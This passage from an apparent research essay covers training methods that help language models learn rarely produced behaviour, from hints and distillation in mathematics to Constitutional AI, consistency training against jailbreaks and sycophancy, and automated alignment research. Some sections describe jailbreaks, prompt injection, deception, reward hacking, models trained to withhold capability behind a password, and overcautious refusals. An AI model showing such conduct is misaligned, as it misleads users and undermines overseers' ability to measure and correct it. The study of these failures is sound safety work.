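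But we can't tell from these results what the base model could already produce. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the finished model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That figure is compatible with a base model that solved the same problems once in 1,000 attempts, and also with one that would never have solved them. The model had presumably also learned from many human proofs of other theorems, which are a more general kind of demonstration.

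A before-and-after comparison would require sampling the earlier model on the same problems with a known budget. Lucky answers would matter less than on AIME, because a computer can check many of the proofs. The Xena Project wrote in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code for such a check.

Even then, a base model that never produced a proof might have been close to having the skills it needed. If a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step raises its success rate to about one in seven attempts.

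## Adding outside information, from hints to full demonstrations

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, researchers can give it information it could not produce itself. The smallest useful addition is the final answer, which for an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, or about 10 bits of information. The largest is a complete worked solution, sometimes thousands of words long. Hints, the opening lines of a solution, and a teacher that scores what the model writes fall between these two. With a small addition, the model still writes most of its own training text, but it must already be close to a solution. A full demonstration can help a model that cannot start the problem, but it may be hard to learn from because it differs so much from what the model would write.

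### The final answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called rationalisation. The model first tries each training question unaided. When it fails, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in the right answer, they keep it, delete the answer from the prompt, and fine-tune the model on the question and reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 72.5% with rationalisation and 68.8% without it.

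Probability theory explains why a known answer could help so much. If $z$ is a line of reasoning and $a$ the correct answer, then

$$\pi(z \mid x, a) = \frac{\pi(z, a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer once in 10,000 tries, conditioning on the answer makes each line of reasoning that ends there 10,000 times more likely. Putting the answer in the prompt only approximates this conditioning. The model may write plausible reasoning and simply attach the answer at the end. The usual check can't catch this, because it tests only the final answer, which the model already had. Even exact conditioning would make lucky guesses 10,000 times more likely, along with sound solutions.

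*ExPO* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The model explains the correct answer in its own words, and the trainer uses these explanations as positive examples when the model's own attempts give no signal. The method depends on how well the model can reason backwards from an answer, and small models can be poor at this. In the experiments by Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, models that saw the right answer and wrote themselves a hint gained only 4.4%.

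### Hints and plans

A hint describes part of the route to the answer. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, let the model write its own hints from a reference solution. Their method, SAGE, handles each training problem as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts without help, usually eight.
2. If all of them fail, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short plan of the procedure.
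3. It makes a new group of attempts with the plan in its prompt. If these fail too, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail.
4. GRPO trains the model on the first group that contains a success.

The model gets no hints after training. Liao and colleagues also work out how strong a hint should be. A group of $G$ attempts gives GRPO a signal only if some succeed and some fail, which has probability

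$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G .$$

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% at a success rate of one half, but only 8% at a success rate of 1% or 99%. A hint that gives away the solution is therefore as useless as no hint. The best hint also changes as the model improves, which may be why freshly written hints worked better than hints fixed before training.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of the training problems when trained with ordinary GRPO, compared with 30.0% with SAGE. Some of the additional successes presumably came with a hint in the prompt, so the trained model may not be able to solve all these problems without one. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model had no hints, rose from 17.8% to 21.9% with GRPO and to 23.9% with SAGE. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it rose from 65.8% to 68.7% and 70.0% respectively.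 In the one timing comparison, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, so comparing them at an equal number of steps favours SAGE. A faster version of SAGE, which took 1.2 times as long as GRPO, scored between the two on all three models tested.

Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method from 2025, takes its hints from a stronger model. When Liao and colleagues ran it with hints from GPT-5.2, it did about as well as GRPO without hints. So hints from a stronger model don't necessarily improve results, although Liao and colleagues developed a competing method. SAGE also depends on a stronger model, because its reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1.

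Results depend on whether the hint stays in the prompt when the trainer updates the model. SAGE keeps it there and relies on the improvement carrying over to prompts without the hint. In a test on very hard problems, Liao and colleagues sampled answers with the hint but updated the model as if it had seen only the problem. The average score fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. The last step of the Sokoban loop has the same mismatch between the prompt used for sampling and the prompt used for the update.

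### The opening of a solution

Giving a model the first lines of a solution can get it past a decision that it almost never gets right. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) cut a human solution at evenly spaced points and choose the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. It trains only on the text it writes, not on the human opening.

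Qu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The first two columns show results on these same training problems, without any opening in the prompt.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without help | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
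| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on human openings that the model completed | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |

The untrained model's success rate on these problems was slightly above zero, so reinforcement learning without help could find some successes. This unaided training accounts for most of the gain in pass@1. The openings mattered more for pass@16, which suggests that they let the model solve additional problems.

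The openings helped most when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easier problems to the training set. Without openings, pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.2%, because training concentrated on problems the model could already solve. Supplying openings raised it to 14.0%. So developers who train on a broad mixture of problems have more reason to supply openings than those who train on hard problems alone.

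Practice from a human opening helps a model even when it later has to start without one. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because the model often goes back over the opening, restates it and tries alternatives, and so learns to succeed from positions it might also reach unaided. They tested this by forbidding the model to repeat or refer to the opening. Performance with the opening improved, but pass@32 without it got worse, as their explanation predicts.

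Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, use partial solutions before reinforcement learning starts. The model reads part of a human solution as a hint but writes its own solution from the beginning. Wu and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the correct solutions, together with correct ones it found unaided. Reinforcement learning from this starting point improved faster and reached higher final scores on three sets of competition problems. Fine-tuning only on the unaided solutions also sped up the early stages, but the final scores were lower. However, a problem counted as hard if the model solved it less than a quarter of the time, so the experiment was not limited to problems the model never solved.

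This result seems to conflict with the last row of the table, since both groups fine-tuned the same model on correct answers obtained with partial human solutions. The reason may be that Qu and colleagues' training text began with the human's own lines, whereas Wu and colleagues had the model write everything. Wu and colleagues also got much worse results when they fine-tuned on the original human solutions. However, the studies used different problems and amounts of data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

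### A teacher that scores the model's own text

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher never writes anything. The teacher only computes how likely it would have been to choose each token, given the problem and everything the student had written so far. In the most common version, the token $y_t$ earns the reward

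$$A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student, and $s_t$ the text so far. A token that the teacher likes better than the student does becomes more likely. A failed answer therefore still gives a signal at every token, even if all eight attempts in a group are wrong.

In self-distillation with an answer key, the teacher is a copy of the same model with the correct solution in its prompt. The student sees only the problem. Training minimises the average difference between their predictions along the student's answer $\hat{y}$,

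$$\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y^{\star}, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big),$$

where $y^{\star}$ is the correct solution and $D$ is a measure of the difference. The solution reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities. This is the method whose gain of 8.5 points Chen and colleagues compared with STONE's 22.7. Fine-tuning on correct solutions brought no gain. These are averages over whole benchmarks, so they do not show how many previously unsolved problems the model learned to solve.

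STONE's larger gain comes partly from its training recipe. The published runs of self-distillation with an answer key stopped each student answer at 1,024 tokens, while STONE allowed 4,096. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter limit cut off 45–68% of answers before they reached a conclusion. When they used the same recipe for both methods on another model, Gemma 4 E4B, the two did equally well. Easier problems can therefore replace an answer key in some settings, but the evidence that they are better is weaker than the main comparison suggests.

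### Tokens the student never samples

A teacher's scores can fail to supply a missing behaviour. Suppose the right next step begins with a token to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 and the student one in a million. The student will almost never generate this token, so the teacher will almost never reward it and can only penalise the token the student generates instead.

*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. It shows that, for a student with separate parameters for each situation, an update on a sampled token changes each other token's probability only in proportion to its current value, so a very rare token stays rare.

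It might seem enough to compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, instead of only the sampled one. But the direction of the comparison matters more. The reverse KL divergence averages the difference over tokens that the student would choose, and the forward KL divergence averages it over tokens that the teacher would choose. Minimising them pushes up the score of token $b$ at the rates

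$$\text{reverse: } \pi_S(b)\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(b)}{\pi_S(b)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \| \pi_T)\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \pi_T(b)-\pi_S(b).$$

If there are only two possible tokens, the example gives a rate of 0.000016 for reverse KL and 0.9 for forward KL, which is about 56,000 times as high. So a teacher can raise the probability of a token that the student never samples, but only with a loss that gives weight to the teacher's choices. Computing reverse KL over the full vocabulary removes sampling noise but still barely raises the token's probability.

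Some methods save compute by comparing only a few tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses only the student's most likely tokens, so it leaves out a correct token that the student is very unlikely to produce. Zhang and colleagues instead use the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, which would include that token.

The full-vocabulary loss also did better in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B by self-distillation with an answer key. The model scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two measures with this loss, versus 82.1 and 57.3 with the sampled-token loss, but training needed more memory. The two losses can differ in the direction of the comparison as well as in the number of tokens, so this gain alone does not show that the sampled-token loss did worse because of missing tokens.

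Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of a missing token when their student and teacher used different special markers to end a response. Because the teacher never used the student's marker, training made that marker less likely, but it did not teach the student to use the teacher's marker. The student could no longer end its answers, which became long and repetitive. Giving both models the same marker, or ignoring the marker's position in training, removed the problem.

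They then designed a method that switches to forward KL only where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. It raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the sampled-token method, while adding at most 7% to the time per training step. Using forward KL at every position did no better.

Shared parameters complicate this analysis, because in a real network updates elsewhere also change a token's probability. When Zhang and colleagues updated many positions together, a sampled token's probability moved in the direction of its own reward only about half the time. Another complication is that even forward KL helps only in situations the student reaches. If a solution needs three unlikely steps in a row, training has to make the first one common before the student's own text regularly reaches the second.

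### Full demonstrations

A complete demonstration includes every step the model is unlikely to produce itself. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) present LUFFY, a method that forms each GRPO group from seven of the model's own answers and one demonstration by DeepSeek-R1. The model imitates the demonstration more strongly when more of its own answers fail. If all seven fail, the group's average mark is 1/8, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no effect.

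On a set of hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY. The trainer still has to decide how strongly to reinforce each token of the demonstration. LUFFY's basic form weights each token in proportion to its current probability, so training mostly reinforces what the model would have written anyway. Yan and colleagues therefore rescale the weights to favour unlikely tokens.

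Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance*, try to find the tokens that matter. Their method, SORT, also acts only when every attempt fails. The model extracts a plan from the reference solution, then computes the probability of each token of that solution with and without the plan in its prompt. A token that becomes much more likely with the plan probably expresses a key decision, whereas routine algebra changes little. The training weight of a token is

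$$\sqrt{p_{\text{without plan}} \times p_{\text{with plan}}}.$$

The table uses the formulas in these papers to compare the push on a demonstrated token at three starting probabilities, leaving out the learning rate and the advantage. For SORT, the plan is assumed to raise the two unlikely tokens' probabilities to 0.5 and leave the likely token's unchanged.

| Method | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.000001 |
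|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| LUFFY without rescaling | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| LUFFY | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| SORT | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

LUFFY and SORT both help with a token that the model chooses once in 100 times. For a token it chooses once in a million times, only ordinary fine-tuning gives a strong push, because fine-tuning on a demonstration amounts to forward KL with the demonstrator as the teacher. The weaker push from LUFFY and SORT protects the model from large changes towards unfamiliar text, but it also makes them poor at teaching something entirely new. Duc and colleagues report that SORT beat GRPO and other guided methods on three models, and that the weakest model gained the most.

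ReLIFT, described in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It collects the hardest questions during reinforcement learning, obtains worked solutions for them, and runs an ordinary fine-tuning step whenever it has enough for a batch.

LUFFY, ReLIFT and several similar methods appeared to beat the simpler recipe of fine-tuning on demonstrations and then using reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that weakened the comparison runs but not the new methods. One bug, in a widely used training library, silently discarded most of each batch during fine-tuning, and the other weighted the examples wrongly. Fixing both raised the fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0% on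 one set of benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |

The figures for LUFFY and ReLIFT come from single runs by Limozin and colleagues, and LUFFY's developers reported 50.1% for the Qwen model. Even so, the corrected recipe is well ahead, especially for Llama, which had seen much less mathematics in pretraining. After fine-tuning on about 46,000 demonstrations, Llama started reinforcement learning with correct answers about 60% of the time, whereas with the mixed methods it started near zero and never exceeded 30%. When successes are this rare, the model's seven failed attempts at each problem add little to the demonstration. It seems better to give such a model many demonstrations first and start reinforcement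 learning once it can sometimes succeed. Limozin and colleagues did not test whether a mixed method would add anything after proper fine-tuning, and they studied only mathematics.

### Facts, methods or habits

A demonstration can supply a fact that the model lacks, a method for a kind of problem, or a general habit such as checking one's work. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) separated habits from correct solutions using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen tended to check its results and backtrack from dead ends, while Llama rarely did either.

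Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning. After this priming, the model improved about as much as the Qwen model. Priming worked about as well when the examples ended in wrong answers, as long as they showed the right behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help. The model therefore needed the behaviours themselves, rather than correct solutions or more room to write, to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

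The experiment used one game, where the model knew all the arithmetic and could easily check an answer. In that game, checking and backtracking amount to a search, and a model that searches longer will find more solutions. Checking and backtracking can't supply a theorem the model has never seen. Tsui shrank the blind spot with about 5,300 examples, which also suggests a missing habit.

Hints and openings mainly supply methods, because a model that succeeds with them only needed help choosing a plan. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that some harder problems require knowledge a model lacks, and that an opening may not be enough for these. In SAGE, the Llama model never solved 30% of the problems during training, although it could use up to three levels of hints.

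*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) is a small study of a case where the missing information is mostly factual. Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in Lua and predicted what each would print. An interpreter ran the programs and supplied the correct output. The model then trained on programs it had got wrong at least once in four tries. On a test of 2,340 new programs, its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after 300 examples, 13.8% after 900 and 16.7% after 2,100. The first round's result was too weak to meet the success criteria Schröder had registered in advance. A single round of training on 2,100 programs written by the original model reached 14.6%, so it is unclear whether the repeated rounds helped beyond providing more data. The same approach brought no gain on larger software tasks.

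These studies do not show how many demonstrations a model generally needs. The number probably depends on how much the examples have in common. Every example of backtracking teaches the same habit, so a few thousand or fewer may be enough for many different problems. Facts about how a programming language treats unusual inputs have less in common, and each new set of examples improved Schröder's model only a little. Llama's 46,000 mathematical demonstrations taught some mixture of facts, methods and habits, and Limozin and colleagues did not test how much a smaller number would have helped.

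### What demonstrations cost

Demonstrations can make a model worse. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, fine-tuning on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 lowered the average mathematics score of all three models, for example from 65.8% to 41.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Yet very similar demonstrations raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.2%, from a baseline that Yan and colleagues reported as 19.0%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Liao and colleagues started from models whose developers had already trained them extensively to follow instructions and reason. Fine-tuning could disrupt the way these models had learned to work, whereas a model fresh from pretraining has much less of an established approach to disrupt.

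Human solutions are also hard to learn from because they are often short and leave out the trial and error that a model relies on. Qu and colleagues report that when they fine-tuned for long, the model memorised the solutions and its answers lost the variety that reinforcement learning needs, but when they stopped early, it didn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one. A model can also copy the form of a solution without the reasoning behind it. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models copied the length of very long demonstrations, which made later reinforcement learning slower and more expensive.

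The damage can extend to other subjects. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 46.7% to 22.5% on two general tests of science and other knowledge after fine-tuning on the mathematical demonstrations. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that forgetting during distillation depends mainly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference in the settings tested. A developer may therefore be able to reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, although the model would then learn less from each example.

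The last drawback is that errors accumulate. An expert's demonstrations show what to do in situations that an expert reaches. After a mistake, the student may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step of a 500-step solution. On average, it gets 0.5 steps wrong if it recovers immediately from every error, but about 107 if every step after the first error is also wrong.

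Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the student reaches, and the student trains on these examples along with the earlier data. On-policy distillation does much the same for text. For self-correction, the teacher would continue from the model's own mistakes instead of showing how to avoid mistakes altogether.

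But the teacher must give good guidance in situations it would not have reached itself. Zhang and colleagues had a teacher continue answers in which the student had started to repeat itself. The teacher rarely repeated itself when answering the original question, but it did so much more often when continuing the student's text. Its probabilities therefore agreed with the student's, and the training signal did little to correct the repetition.

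## Self-generated corrections for honesty, refusal and other conduct

Refusing to help with a burglary, admitting ignorance or telling users that their sum is wrong takes a sentence or two, whereas a mathematical solution can contain hundreds of steps that a model might get wrong. Most language models can write such a refusal, admission or correction when asked, but they may lack the tendency to do so unprompted at the right moment. Developers also rarely have an answer key for conduct, so they rely on a person or another model to judge it.

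A self-correction pipeline should therefore work well if the model behaves well on request. It may fail if the model sometimes behaves well but can't tell good conduct from bad. If no known prompt produces the desired behaviour, the pipeline has no correct examples to train on.

### Constitutional AI's revision stage

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to respond harmlessly without any human labels of harmful answers. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful. In the first of two training stages, it corrected itself under written principles:

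1. The model receives a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app for the job.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking.
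4. The model repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions, each under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the request followed directly by a revised answer. The principle, the first answer and the critique do not appear.

The 182,831 requests produced about 730,000 revised answers. Bai and colleagues added about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful. People had written the principles, about a quarter of the harmful requests, and some example critiques and revisions, which kept the model from confusing the two tasks. The pipeline therefore included outside information, though far less than if people had written an answer to every request.

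The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. A scoring model trained on human judgements rated each further revision as less harmful but also less helpful. In conversations with paid testers, the fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was less helpful than either. A second stage, reinforcement learning with a model as judge, brought larger gains in harmlessness. The revision stage was meant partly to reduce the exploration that this second stage would need, and a good starting policy has the same role in the coverage theorems.

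The critiques contributed little. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well, and the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In mathematics, a critique can help by locating the wrong step, but here the instruction already specified what kind of answer to write, and the model knew how to write it.

### From a prompted context to an unprompted one

Leaving out the principle in the last step is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a certain text in its prompt as it does with it. If $k$ is the principle, $y$ the first answer and $c$ the critique, the revised answers $y'$ to a request $x$ come from the distribution

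$$q(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y,\,c} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(c \mid x, y, k)\,\pi(y' \mid x, y, c, k),$$

and fine-tuning moves the model's answers to the bare request towards $q$. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request once in 1,000 tries when it sees only the request, and 95 times in 100 when it revises under a principle. A model that imitated the revisions perfectly would refuse 95% of the time. In the earlier terms, the principle cuts the coverage coefficient from 1,000 to about 1.05. But if the revised answers never refuse, the training set contains no refusals.

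Bai and colleagues trained on all the revisions without checking them, which is reasonable only when nearly all of them are good. If only 5% were good, a model trained to imitate them all would give good answers 5% of the time, so the pipeline would need a judge to select the good revisions.

A newer version resembles self-distillation with an answer key. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) put the text to be learned in the teacher's prompt instead of a correct solution, and the student again learns from its own answers, generated without that text. In one application, the text was notes the model wrote about its own games of Sokoban. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B-Instruct won 9.4% of games without the notes and 48.4% with them in its prompt. After distillation, it won 53.9% without them.

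The closest they came to testing conduct was an experiment with system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation. With a prompt optimised for recognising hate speech, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 30.7% to 69.5%. After distillation it reached 83.1% without the prompt, so distillation can take a model beyond its prompted performance. However, the task was to label other people's text, and a model can learn to recognise abuse without becoming less willing to write it.

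For very rare conduct, the older method of fine-tuning on text that the prompted model wrote, as Bai and colleagues did, may work better. Ye and colleagues use reverse KL over the student's most likely tokens, which does little to raise the probability of a token that the student almost never chooses. A model that nearly always begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" might therefore learn little about refusing. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the first words of a refusal.

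Developers have extended the approach from avoiding harm to shaping a whole personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts from a written constitution and adds synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. It reports that this text helps, and suggests that the model may pick up nuances that the constitution doesn't mention. But it relies partly on other models to classify the results, which it acknowledges may introduce bias and circularity.

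### When the model already behaves well on request

Many failures of conduct appear only under pressure. A model may refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions but comply when the request is part of a story, or it may answer a question correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer. The model's response to the plain prompt can then serve as the correction.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer a prompt the same way whether or not it included pressure towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). For jailbreaks, they kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. On one test set, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell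 from 67.8% to 2.9%.

The model also became more reluctant to answer harmless questions that look dangerous. It answered 75.5% of them after this training, compared with 88.3% after a milder version that matched the model's internal activity instead of its words. But the milder version let through 38.1% of jailbreaks on average, compared with 5.7% for this training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this.

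Another experiment by Irpan and colleagues shows that Gemma 2 2B could already give the better answer. They recorded the model's internal activity on a plain question, then copied it in while the model processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%, without any training. Irpan and colleagues say their method only makes existing good behaviour more robust and doesn't teach new good behaviour.

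Fresh corrections also keep the data in line with the developer's current rules. If a company changes its written guidelines and retrains the model on plain requests, the model's new answers will reflect the change, whereas a fixed set of old refusals will not. But a model's own text may not always be the best source. Answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results on sycophancy, but on one test Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer unnecessary refusals when trained on its predecessor's refusals than when trained on its own.

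### A search for training methods across ten failures

The broadest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented and tested training methods aimed at ten alignment failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

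Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Some scored answers by fixed rules, some used a language model as judge, and some graded whole conversations. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed,

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}},$$

and combined these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 34% in the ordinary way but scores only 17% on this measure. If any benchmark fails to improve, the whole score is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and an additional benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them.

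The rules forbade training data from the agents or from any larger model. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 74% used text written by the model being trained, 94% used templates or other programmatic data, and 88% used public datasets. Most methods combined several sources. In the best method against deception, Gemma-2-2B answered simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and was then trained to give the same answers under pressure to say something false. When the prompt contained a false claim, the training text began with a fixed corrective phrase, followed by the model's own answer. Corresponding examples with true claims kept the model from learning to contradict everything.

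Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports in its summary of the study that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed 85% on average over several runs, while proposals by six experienced researchers closed 20%. The agents had an advantage because they could test over 150 versions, while the researchers submitted a single idea without seeing results. The best methods also beat the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to larger models.

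In one set of runs on sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the data. Ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even when the agents could build any data they liked, including the model's own answers. When they could train the model towards the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, as in context distillation, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions they closed 26.4%, mostly by also using activation steering to shift the frozen copy's internal activity away from sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

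Chen and colleagues used only models that initially scored above 5% on every safety benchmark, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked an ability. Their study therefore shows that a model can turn conduct it already shows fairly often into a habit, but it provides little evidence about conduct the model never shows. The same limit applies to the study's largest test, because the model being trained, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, had already received some training on good conduct. In that test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples, which closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

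The claim that general ability survived is also uncertain. Instruction-following scores fell after training for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 items, the test could not reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The ten failures cover admitting ignorance, refusing and resisting flattery, but not a model reporting its own errors. Tsui found that models correct errors in a user's message that they miss in their own work, which suggests that they have some of the ability. But telling a user about a mistake after delivering the work is a different behaviour, and none of these experiments trained a model to do it.

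### When the model can't recognise good conduct

A pipeline that selects among revisions needs a judge that tends to pick the better one, even if the model already produces many good answers. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and the pipeline keeps the answer the judge picks from each pair. If the judge picks the honest answer in 90% of pairs that contain one honest and one flattering answer, flattery falls from 50% to 30% of the kept answers. If it picks at random, flattery stays at 50%. If it picks the flattering answer in 70% of those pairs, flattery rises to 60%.

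Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a general version of this. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes bad conduct more common if badly behaved answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. In most of their tests, the score barely predicted conduct, and the rate of bad conduct differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers.

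The researchers also tested what happens when a model that already behaves badly corrects itself. They fine-tuned models on examples in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agrees. The models then tended to agree with wrong answers too. Training these models on drafts they had reviewed and revised themselves raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Having each model grade its answers and training it on the graded text raised sycophancy by 6.0 points. Training the models on their own first answers lowered it by only 0.7 points.

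Africa and Mani attribute this difference to scoring and selection. But neither of the two methods with the larger increases chooses among several answers, so in the first method the rewriting itself probably made the answers more sycophantic. The rewriting prompt asked only for an improved version and contained no principle against flattery, so the result does not show that a critique under an explicit principle would have failed. An external scoring model also made sycophancy worse, so replacing the scoring model is not enough if the new one also scores sycophantic answers higher.

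The method of Irpan and colleagues also made these models more sycophantic, by 10 points on average. Africa and Mani attribute the conflicting results to the starting models. The models Irpan and colleagues used usually answered plain prompts well, but these models often answered even plain prompts sycophantically, and consistency training spread whatever behaviour the plain prompt produced. The danger may be smaller for assistants that have already had instruction training. Across the five methods that train on self-generated answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the Llama models without instruction training and hardly changed in the versions with it.

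Self-refinement did lower the rate of exploits, by roughly 10 points, in models trained to exploit flaws in their tasks. Africa and Mani suggest that retraining disrupted these exploits because they were varied and fragile, whereas agreeing with the user was a single stable habit that persisted through every rewrite.

A judge may also detect one part of good conduct and miss another. When Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of conduct at once, the version with the best safety score reached 48 on their combined measure, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed a separate check for such refusals scored 22. Without that check, a pipeline would have selected the overcautious model. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem in their second stage, where too much training against a model's judgements led to harsh replies and stock phrases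 of reassurance.

Admissions of ignorance are especially hard to judge because any model can write "I don't know", but whether it should depends on what that model knows. A general-purpose judge could reward the phrase every time or never. Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with a known answer is a better test, but it again requires an answer key.

### When no known prompt produces the behaviour

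A model might withhold a behaviour, so its absence from samples does not prove that the model is incapable of it. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

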